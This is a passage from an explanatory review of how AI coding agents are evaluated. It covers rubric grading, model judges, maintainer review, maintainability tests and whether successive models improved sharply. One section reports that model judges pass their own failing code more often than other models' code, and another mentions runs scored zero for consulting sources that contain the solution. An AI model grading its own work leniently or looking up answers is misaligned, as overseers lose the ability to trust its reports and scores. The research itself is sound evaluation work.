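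GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average score of 78.1, but completed only 6 of the 43 features (14.0 percent). Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 61.7 and completed three. An agent can have a high average score but complete few features because each feature has about 17 criteria. An agent that met each criterion independently 90 percent of the time would meet all 17 for only about one feature in six.

Unfinished code and missing connections accounted for 72 percent of the lost points. For instance, an agent might write the code that handles a request but never register it, so no request reaches it. Agents also did worse when more of the requirements were implicit. They averaged 75.0 on features with less than a quarter of their criteria implicit or derived, and 56.8 on features with more than half. Feature size made little difference. This fits the idea that agents have more trouble working out what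 is wanted than handling a large amount of work, but the researchers explored twelve possible explanations, and the link with implicit requirements is not statistically significant after correcting for that.

More documentation didn't obviously help. When the researchers gave Qwen3.7-Max prepared notes about the repository in three forms, its average score on 28 features changed by between −1.5 and +0.7 points. Repeating the work made more difference. Over three runs on all 43 features, the model met 68.4 percent of the criteria in at least one run but only 33.2 percent in all three.

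The accepted solutions' score of 98.35 isn't a fair human baseline, because the criteria came partly from those solutions. Developers had also produced the solutions in conversation with a coding agent, often clarifying the request along the way, while the tested agents received everything in one document and couldn't ask questions. The score doesn't count good structure, which the researchers recorded separately, so a maintainer could still refuse a change that delivers everything in the document.

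### Models as judges

Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 do most of the grading. On one set of changes, its verdicts agreed with those of human experts for 95.2 percent of the criteria. Agreement fell to 70.3 percent when the judge got only a short description of each criterion, without the detailed conditions. It was 78.0 percent for a judge that got the conditions but searched the repository by itself. Precise criteria and the right evidence therefore seem to matter a great deal. However, the experts were shown the system's verdicts and asked whether they were justified, which makes agreement more likely than grading from scratch would.

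The researchers also tested the judge with worthless changes, a check any tester can easily repeat. Empty changes and unrelated edits scored 0. Code with the expected names but no content scored 4 out of 100, so the judge wasn't simply matching familiar words.

A model can also write the criteria. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore each repository in SWE-bench Verified and write roughly ten criteria per task, weighted from 1 to 3. A second model then read only the issue and the proposed change, and marked each criterion as met or unmet. If a change meets criteria with weights 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. Writing the criteria costs about 25 cents per task, and judging a change costs about half a cent.

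Changes that passed the tests scored higher than changes that failed in 82.6 percent of randomly chosen pairs for the same task. The score is much less reliable as a measure of how good a change is. The human patches that the projects had merged averaged only 0.814, and nearly a tenth scored below 0.5. When the agent wrote a new set of criteria for the same task, a change's score moved by about 0.11 on average. Comparing two agents therefore requires the same criteria for both.

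Individual verdicts can be badly wrong. Four agents made the same one-line change to a Django setting, and the judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. A change to Astropy scored 0.943 although it contained a malformed line that stopped the program from loading. The judge can also detect faults that tests miss. One Django change passed every test but broke how the framework groups results when a programmer requests a particular order, and a check against one of the written criteria revealed the fault. Running the code first and using the judge only for what the tests can't settle would avoid the worst of these errors.

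Judges also tend to be lenient with their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether code would pass particular tests, so that the right answer was known. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1.8 times as often. These errors were rare for GPT-5, which was right 97 percent of the time overall. They may not be favouritism, since a model that misreads a requirement when writing code may misread it again when judging, but the effect on a ranking is the same. In another part of the study, a panel of judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

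When a judge is asked which of two changes is better, the order in which it sees them may also affect its verdict. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that much of the judges' error came from the order of the options. A tester should show each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes.

### When reviewers disagree

People also disagree, and how much depends on the question. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters judged whether 150 automatic checks correctly expressed a project's written rules, and they agreed on 94 percent of them. Pereira and colleagues had three experts sort 60 review comments into found bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and pairs of experts agreed between 48 and 75 percent of the time. In *VeeReview* (2026), people labeled 25 pull requests, and their agreement was 0.154 on a scale where 0 is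 chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers couldn't tell whether their automatic grader was wrong or the people were.

Using several reviewers can help show whether a high rate of disagreement comes from carelessness or from different standards. Suppose each of three maintainers has a 68 percent chance of accepting any gold patch, independently of the others. A majority of them would then accept 76 percent of the patches. If the majority still accepts only 68 percent, because all three reject the same patches, those patches probably have real faults by today's standards, and more reviewers won't raise the baseline.

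The adjusted gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The pytest gap may be the largest because the project has unusually high standards, or because its reviewer does. METR had only one reviewer each for Sphinx and pytest, so it couldn't separate a project's standards from its reviewer's.

### Whether a maintainer's taste is the right standard

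The best reason to rely on maintainers is that they know reasons for the design that aren't in the code and have to maintain the result. An agent whose work they keep rejecting isn't much use to them, however well it does on tests. But a maintainer can be wrong about design, and a reviewer trained like the programmers Parnas criticised would probably have approved the worse of his two versions. METR points out that open-source maintainers' standards may also change as agents write more of the code. If they do, acceptance rates could rise without any improvement in the work.

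Maintainers can defend their taste more easily when they can name a consequence. "If somebody redirects the warnings, half of this message will stay on the screen" is a prediction that anyone can test. "I prefer shorter functions" is a preference with no specific prediction, but it can still count as a non-blocking criterion because consistency has some value to the people who read the code every day. Asking maintainers to write the consequence beside each blocking criterion would show whether it rests on a prediction or a preference, and a second maintainer could then dispute the prediction instead of the preference.

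To judge whether an agent understood the codebase, the tester also needs to know which objections depend on knowledge of that codebase. "This is too long" could apply to code from any project, but "we already have a function for this in the base layer" identifies a fact that the agent could have found and didn't. METR's single category for code quality doesn't separate these two kinds of objection. Counting them separately would take each reviewer a few seconds per change.

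## Whether the codebase is easier to change afterwards

A change can pass its tests and satisfy a reviewer but still make the next change harder, and the difficulty appears only when somebody attempts it. For example, the long warnings that Opus 4.8 wrote for `jsonschema` would go wrong only after somebody redirected them.

### The follow-on change test

A follow-on change test makes that attempt deliberately:

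1. Make two copies of the repository. Add the model's change to one and a human's change for the same task to the other. If the task was only to improve existing code, leave the second copy as it was.
2. Run the same tests on both copies. Count failures separately, because code that doesn't work is hard to build on whatever its design.
3. Choose the next tasks without looking at either copy, for example from the project's later history. Check that neither copy already does what they ask for.
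4. Give the tasks to developers or agents who worked on neither copy. Assign the copies at random and don't reveal who wrote them.
5. Compare how many tasks they complete, how long they take and how many old tests they break.
6. Run some tasks on two identical copies as well, to see how much the results differ by chance.

The result depends largely on which tasks are chosen. In Parnas's program, for example, a letter counter that reads the packed text directly makes the next task harder if that task is to change the packing, but not if it is to print the index in reverse order. Most tasks from a project's history won't involve the design decision being tested, so a small average difference can hide a large difference on a few tasks. But choosing only tasks that revisit the decision exaggerates how often it matters. A tester should use both kinds of task and report the results separately.

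### New developers on inherited code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran such a test with people in *Echoes of AI* (2025). They had published their plan beforehand as *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024). In the first phase, volunteers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, producing 39 working solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other people, mostly professional developers, each extended a randomly assigned solution without AI help.

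The median time was 136 minutes on code written with AI and 173 minutes on the rest, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-written code to 38 minutes slower. About half of all participants had taken breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. The second phase also had 75 people instead of the 128 the researchers wanted, which left only a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The results make a severe slowdown unlikely, but they are too imprecise to show whether AI-written code is slightly faster or slightly slower to change.

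The two kinds of code seemed to have different weaknesses. People who extended the AI-assisted code made an already complicated method worse in 55 percent of solutions, generally by adding a branch for the new search option, compared with 31 percent for people who extended code written without AI. But the first group also simplified such methods more often, in 20 percent of solutions compared with 9 percent. The second group more often passed many loose numbers and strings between methods.

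The study took place in late 2024, and none of the first-phase participants handed the whole task to an agent. Its results therefore provide little evidence about code that agents write largely by themselves.

### Agents building on agents' code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used agents both to write code and to change it afterwards. They took tasks from four benchmarks, emptied the relevant functions in the starting code and had an agent write them again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for existing behaviour and still failed the tests for the benchmark's issue. The same model then tried to resolve that issue once in the original human code and once in the copy with the agent's functions.

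Success was lower on the agent's code than on the human version in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was from 45.2 to 32.0 percent, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell 7.7 points and GPT-5's rose 0.8. The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring tasks and about 4 for bug fixes. Each model had only one attempt per version, and some of the differences come from very few tasks. For example, GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on one benchmark was two tasks out of 16. But in the 454 cases where a model succeeded on only one version, that was the human version about 292 times, which is too lopsided to be chance.

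The clearest warning sign was a difference in how the agent's and the human's functions handled bad input or errors, such as the agent's code quietly returning an empty value where the human code raised an error. When the two versions differed in this way, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. The existing tests had missed these differences, so the two versions weren't equivalent, and part of what Patel and colleagues call poor maintainability may be undetected bugs.

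The human version also had an advantage unrelated to its quality, because it was public code that the models had probably trained on. Disguising such code lowered success by several points in the SchrodingerRepo experiment. The effect should be smaller here, since the agents rewrote only three or four functions per task on average, but it could explain some of the gap.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents did each second and third task twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Five harnesses and two models produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own work. If all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, success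 fell from 33.6 to 19.6 percent. On the first task, where both starting points were identical, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

Most of the loss came from mistakes that the agents had already made. In 68 percent of the later tasks, the agent's starting code failed a hidden test from an earlier task, and agents almost never fixed the failure. One agent had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from text. It lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, an error that the hidden tests caught but the agent couldn't see. When the next task required similar behaviour elsewhere, the agent copied its faulty method. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

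In the 619 cases where the agent's code passed every earlier test and hadn't already solved the next task, agents succeeded 57.0 percent of the time on their own code and 54.3 percent on the developers' code. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the main problem agents leave behind is unrepaired failures, and that the agents' working code is as good a starting point as the developers'.

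That goes a little too far. The 57.0 percent counts only attempts that also kept the old tests passing. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a gap of three points is still possible. Patel and colleagues found several gaps of about that size. The changes were also small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' version. The median project had 1,744 lines, which somebody can read in an afternoon, and poor structure does little harm in a program that short.

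However, the 68 percent figure probably overstates the problem, because a real project keeps the tests for earlier work in the repository, where an agent can run them. About a quarter of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched function inputs, and some of those may reflect the developers' own choices.

One case does look like a design failure. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. When code from later in the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere in the module, 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version. The comparison is slightly unfair because the people who wrote the later code knew the replacement existed,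 but the whole module still needed the repair.

None of these three experiments compared a model's refactoring with leaving the code alone. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether a model improves a codebase, since the main benefit of refactoring comes in later work.

### What the usual code measures miss

Follow-on tests are slow, so people often judge maintainability from the code itself. Four measures are common:

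- Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. It is one plus the number of decisions, such as `if` statements and loops.
- Duplication is the share of lines that repeat code found elsewhere, exactly or nearly.
- Coupling is the number of links between a module and the rest of the program.
- Churn is the number of lines that programmers add, change or delete over some period.

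All four can mislead. Suppose a company's billing program contains these two functions:

```python
def late_fee(days):
    return 5 if days > 30 else 0

def reminder_fee(days):
    return 5 if days > 30 else 0
```

Each function has one decision, so each has a complexity of 2. An agent tidying the program replaces both with a single function, `overdue_fee`. Total complexity falls from 4 to 2, and the duplication is gone. But suppose a law sets the late fee and the company chooses the reminder fee. When the law changes, a programmer will edit `overdue_fee` and accidentally change the reminder fee too.

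Merging the functions would have been right if one company policy had set both fees, as it was for the scoring rules that an AI assistant had left duplicated on every screen. Whether the merger improves the design depends on why the fees are equal, which no measure of the code can detect because the two functions look the same either way.

A quality score averaged over files also can't show that a program is many times longer than it needs to be. Borg and colleagues scored their participants' solutions with CodeHealth, a commercial measure made by the lead author's employer, which rates code from 1 to 10 and deducts points for known faults in each file. One participant, who used AI as much as possible, added 10,788 lines and got 8.88, the second-highest score in the first phase. The longest addition without AI was 660 lines. Most of the 10,788 lines were comments, tests and a styling library,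 so they may not have done much harm.

These measures were also poor predictors of the follow-on test results. Patel and colleagues found that differences in complexity and length between the human and agent versions did not help predict which version would lead to failure. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of an agent's earlier change, including its size, complexity and how many other parts of the program it affected. None was clearly linked to trouble with the next task, but they had only 36 such cases to analyse. Earlier changes seemed to help when they had touched the functions that the next task needed.

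### Agents that keep extending their own programs

Small changes to somebody else's project give an agent few chances to make large design mistakes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents start with an empty folder and build a program in several stages. One of the 36 problems is a tool for searching source code. It first handles only Python, then JavaScript and C++ as well. Later stages add syntax-based search, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to redo much of it in the second.

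The instructions describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design and has to work with it in later stages. Each of the 196 stages takes place in a new session, and tests from earlier stages count again in later ones.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8 percent of stages, or 28.1 percent excluding tests from earlier stages. Across all models, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7 between the first stage and the last. The complexity of the worst function rose from 27.5 to 69.0, and duplication grew by 96 percent. The average cost of a stage more than doubled.

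Programs with more features naturally contain more complicated functions, so Orlanski and colleagues also calculated two shares. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

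Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with a complexity above 10. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. For example, suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions that each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. The first function weighs 160 and the other four weigh 20 each, so erosion is 160 / 240, or 0.67.

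Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs, and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The researchers compared the agents' programs with 473 Python repositories of all sizes:

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average or typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

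The third row isn't a fair comparison. A step for an agent was a whole new set of requirements, while a step for the human repositories was the interval between two sampled commits (saved changes in a project's history). Many of those repositories had also had years to clean up early mistakes. The last row is more informative, though the difference in age affects it too.

Programs scored much better when the agents were told to avoid bloated code. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. If lower erosion made programs easier to extend, we would expect that share to rise. The extra instructions may have distracted the model from correctness, but the result is still a good reason not to treat erosion as a measure of how hard code is to change. Erosion is also easy to manipulate.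 Splitting the 100-line function above into two pieces with complexities of 8 and 9 would reduce the program's erosion from 0.67 to zero, even if the pieces had to pass a dozen variables back and forth.

### More code, but the same architecture

Ghimire and Damian mention this result alongside two others that seem hard to reconcile. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) studied single-file exercises and whole systems built by agents, and found that more capable models wrote more bloated and more tightly coupled code. Detailed instructions didn't prevent this. The amount of code predicted structural decline almost perfectly, which is less surprising if decline means a count of faults, since a longer program has more room for them.

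The link with capability doesn't always hold either. In *SlopCodeBench*, average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. Bloat may depend at least as much on how a company trains its models as on how capable they are.

The other result comes from established projects. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 open-source Java projects that had started using agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of agent use, over about six months before and after adoption. It counted architectural smells, which are faults in how the parts of a program depend on one another. In a cyclic dependency, for example, the billing module uses the customer module, which also uses billing, so changing either alone is hard. Other smells include a hub, which uses many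 parts and is used by many, and an oversized component with too many jobs.

The number of smells rose by 1.1 percent, which is well within chance, while the amount of code grew by 12.8 percent. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell, by 6.7 percent on the researchers' scale. The projects still had about as many smells as before, so this fall doesn't show that agents improved the architecture, and Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading it that way.

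The three findings concern different levels of a program, so they conflict less than they seem to. In one *SlopCodeBench* problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines. A function can grow that much without adding links between modules, and a count of architectural smells would not include that growth. Larsen and Moghaddam cite an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, in which code complexity rose by 41 percent.

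The agents also had different amounts of freedom. In *SlopCodeBench*, they designed each program from scratch, without human review. The Java projects were more than six years old on average and had about 45,000 lines, so most of the important boundaries already existed, and maintainers could reject changes that ignored them.

Six months may also be too short for the architecture to change much. A project counted as using agents if it had an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or a commit that credited an AI tool, so agents may not have written most of its new code. Cyclic dependencies far outnumbered the other smells, so the total is a poor measure of the others.

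Ghimire and Damian looked for broken boundaries more directly, in 7,480 commits to projects with written dependency rules. Commits made with an agent's help broke a rule 0.29 percent of the time, and other commits 0.16 percent. With only 14 breaks in total, this difference could easily be due to chance.

One explanation that fits all of these results is that agents write more code than necessary and keep adding it to existing functions, but mostly respect the module boundaries they find. They would then do worst when they have to choose the boundaries themselves. To test this, the same agent could extend two versions of a program, one with modules laid out by an experienced developer and one with modules the agent laid out itself.

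### Review records from 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a Harvard study first released in January and updated in August, provides the largest body of evidence from ordinary work. It covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events, such as code changes, tasks and meetings, recorded between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare adopters with firms that hadn't adopted them yet.

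After firms adopted coding agents, they added 30 percent more code and opened 23 percent more pull requests. The number of tasks they completed didn't clearly rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck.

Slower reviews aren't good evidence of worse code. With 23 percent more pull requests and roughly the same number of engineers, each pull request would probably wait longer even if the code were perfect. The increase in revisions and comments is better evidence, because a queue alone wouldn't cause it. But that increase could also come from larger changes, or from reviewers becoming stricter once they knew colleagues were using agents, as the survey by Rahman and colleagues would suggest.

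Review also removes some faults before they enter the codebase and can make later changes harder. The study therefore shows that firms put more effort into getting changes accepted, but not whether the accepted code was easier or harder to work with.

Researchers could use records like these to answer that question by following each accepted change. For every file an agent altered, they could measure how long the next change took, how many revisions it needed, and whether a bug fix soon followed. Teams may give agents the easier files, so the best comparison is with the same file's earlier history. Churn alone wouldn't show that the code was bad, because programmers also rewrite code when customers like a feature and ask for more of it.

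## Whether there was a leap: comparing successive models on the same measure

Karpathy's claim is about a change from one generation of models to the next, so tests of a single model can't confirm or refute it. Somebody has to measure older and newer models in the same way and compare the results with their release dates. They also have to decide what would count as a leap, because people use the word for three different things:

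- a jump in level, when a new model scores well above where the earlier trend would have put it
- a faster pace, when scores start to rise more quickly from some date on
- the crossing of a threshold, when steady gains carry agents past the point where using them saves more work than it causes

A faster pace of improvement takes a while to show. Suppose a score has been rising by 12 points a year and the pace doubles in October. The score would be only 2 points above the old trend by December and 12 points above it by the following October. Karpathy noticed a change within weeks, so a faster pace alone probably can't explain it.

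### How steady gains can feel sudden

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the result, it completes an *n*-step task with probability *p*ⁿ. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |

A programmer who gives agents 10-step tasks would hardly notice if the success rate per step rose from 98 to 99.5 percent. On 50-step tasks, the same improvement more than doubles the success rate for the whole task.

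Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, because they can notice a mistake and repair it. An agent that goes wrong on 2 percent of its steps but repairs three-quarters of those mistakes is effectively 99.5 percent reliable on each step. Agents could therefore seem to leap forward just by getting better at reading test failures. But that helps only with mistakes that cause a visible failure. An agent could not have learned from an error message that nanochat didn't need DDP.

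The time lost to failures makes the change feel even sharper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and after a failure the programmer spends 40 minutes untangling the agent's work and then 60 doing the task. The expected time with the agent is 20 + 100 × (1 − success rate) minutes. That is 84 minutes at a 36 percent success rate, which is longer than doing the task by hand, and 42 minutes at 78 percent. The agent starts to save time once its success rate passes 60 percent, and a programmer whose agent crosses that point could reasonably say that it used not to work and now does.

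The release that feels like the leap then depends on the work people give it. Willison dates the first jump to Claude Opus 4.5. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, describes three such moments in twelve months, the first with the later Opus 4.6, when a category of things he had written off became possible. Crossing a threshold and a jump in level would both look like this to a user, so personal accounts can't separate the two.

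### METR's trend in maintainer acceptance

METR's blinded review comes closest to tracking design quality over time, because the same maintainers judged changes by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR fitted a straight line to the results by release date. After adjustment for the golden baseline, maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. That difference is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The results also varied by project. Acceptance fell behind test scores by 21.4 points a year on Sphinx, but on scikit-learn it rose 12.1 points a year faster than test scores, with a standard error of 10.

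Maintainers' acceptance still rose. METR reports that, without the adjustment, it rose 15.5 points a year more slowly than test scores. The adjustment increases only the rate for acceptance, so the adjusted and unadjusted differences together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18.

The widening gap is no sign that newer models' passing changes were less acceptable to maintainers than older models'. On average, maintainers accepted roughly 58 percent of the changes that passed the tests, after the adjustment. If that share had never changed, a 28-point rise in test scores would have brought only a 16-point rise in acceptance, and the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year. METR found that it widened slightly less than that.

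The acceptance rate alone can also hide progress. Maintainers accepted hardly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of Opus 4's attempts failed only on code quality, where 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next Anthropic model in the study, mainly improved code quality. Someone who watched only the acceptance rate would have missed the first improvement and might have been surprised by the second.

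METR's data can't test Karpathy's claim because the newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, came out before the change he described.

### Five points and three lines

The Entropic Thoughts post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much bolder conclusion from the same data, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares three descriptions of the merge rates: a gentle upward slope, a single step towards the end of 2024, and no change. It tests them with leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits each description to four of the five models, predicts the merge rate of the fifth, and repeats this until each model has been left out once. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the slope, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for no change.

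In percentage points, those are typical errors of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0, which are too close to choose between with five models. The description with the smallest error also implies that nothing had improved since mid-2024, but the author's own reading of the chart includes a step up at the end of that year.

The method also makes a slope hard to detect here. The oldest model came out about eight months before the second, while the other four came out within about seven months of one another. When the method drops the oldest, it has to extend a line fitted to those four back about eight months. At 18 points a year, the gain across the four would be only about 11 points. Each model attempted 95 tasks, which leaves its adjusted rate uncertain by roughly 12 points either way, so a real 11-point improvement could easily look flat.

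Readers who replied to the post objected that the sample mixed flagship models with mid-sized ones, which blurs any trend. Others said the noticeable jump came with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which aren't in the data, or that the harnesses had improved more steadily than the models. METR used one harness throughout, so it would have missed gains from better harnesses. The author concedes that a jump may have followed Sonnet 4.5, but points out that people also announced big improvements throughout 2025. That is a good reason to be wary of impressions, though the statistics don't show that those people were wrong.

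The choice of standard also changes when a model reaches a threshold. According to Entropic Thoughts, METR expects a model to succeed half the time on 50-minute tasks if success is measured by tests, but only on 8-minute tasks if maintainers judge the work. A programmer who needs a model to complete half of her 30-minute tasks would find it good enough by the test standard but far from good enough by the maintainers' standard.

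### When the test changes instead of the model

FrontierCode could in principle show whether agents have improved by maintainers' criteria, but it has changed twice since June 2026. For this reason, *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps version 1.1 separate from 2.0. Cognition published scores for the same models on both versions, which show how much a model's score depends on the version.

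| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | −22.7 |

Comparing Opus 5.5's score on version 2.0 with Muse Wonder's on version 1.1 would make Opus look like the weaker model. Adding a constant to the newer scores wouldn't fix the comparison, because the drop between versions varied by model, from 9 to 26 points. Opus 5.5's lead over SWE-2 also depends on the version, at 4.6 points on one and 21.6 on the other.

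Lu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three scores on version 1.0: 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. The 20-point difference between its 34.3 percent and Opus 5.5's 54.6 percent is not good evidence of a leap, because the Opus 5.5 score comes from version 1.1. That version also has its own rule for internet use, under which any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution scores zero.

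The six models in the table are all much newer than the jump Karpathy described, so their scores can't show whether there was a break in late 2025 or a steady climb through it. On version 1.1, they score within 8 points of one another. Adding older models to version 1.1 would help only if they ran under the same conditions. Epoch AI reports each model at its best reasoning effort, and the models run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so a rise from one model to the next can come partly from the harness.

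*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, shows how much the test setup can change the measured gain between models. The Center ran successive models in Terminus-2, a plain harness that gives the model only a command line, and hid each project's history so that agents couldn't look up the fix. Opus 4.5 scored 51.4 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7, a gain of 5.3 points. Anthropic's figures for the same two models were 51.6 and 53.4, a gain of 1.8. Replacing Terminus-2 with Codex raised the scores of OpenAI's models by between 4 points (GPT-5.4) and 25 points (GPT-5).

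The choice of harness can even determine whether a test shows a difference between two models. GPT-5.4 beat the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 in Codex. A programmer who changed model and harness at the same time in December 2025 couldn't have known which had improved.

A fixed set of tasks can hide a leap between successive models, because scores have little room to rise once models solve almost everything in the set. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 even an expanded set was nearly saturated.

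### How much faster developers work

If a model crosses a threshold of usefulness, developers should finish work faster with it. In early 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent).

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the original developers 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. If both studies' estimates for the original developers are right, agents went from slowing those developers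 down to speeding them up, which is a threshold in the sense above. But both new intervals include zero, and the original developers' intervals from the two studies overlap.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half of their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

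Suppose AI halves the time on 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, saving 20 percent overall. If developers withhold from the study 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving is only about 7 percent. Because withholding tasks can lower the estimate in this way, METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

Measuring time was also a problem. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some didn't finish all the tasks for which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them.

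*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 percent across the sample and 12 percent on tasks that developers had predicted AI would speed up substantially. The 12 percent figure supports METR's worry, since the tasks developers withheld were presumably of this kind. It also suggests that, on the tasks that did enter the study, developers expected a much larger speed-up than AI gave.

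Surveys avoid the problem of refusal but rely on memory. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. If accurate, these estimates imply a large gain in the year to March 2026 and a somewhat smaller one the year after. But METR's first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025, found that AI slowed people down. Both results could be right, because the two studies involved different people and value isn't the same as speed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group.

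None of this shows that a jump happened in December 2025. The second experiment began in August, so it includes months of work with models older than Opus 4.5, and METR doesn't separate out the work done after its release.

### A faster pace since October 2025

The best evidence of a leap concerns the pace of improvement. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but thinks other causes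 probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

That break comes at about the right time. Its estimated size depends on choices in the analysis, ranging from 1.1 (hardly a change) to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried. The estimate is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. One possible reason is that earlier scores understated Anthropic's older models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

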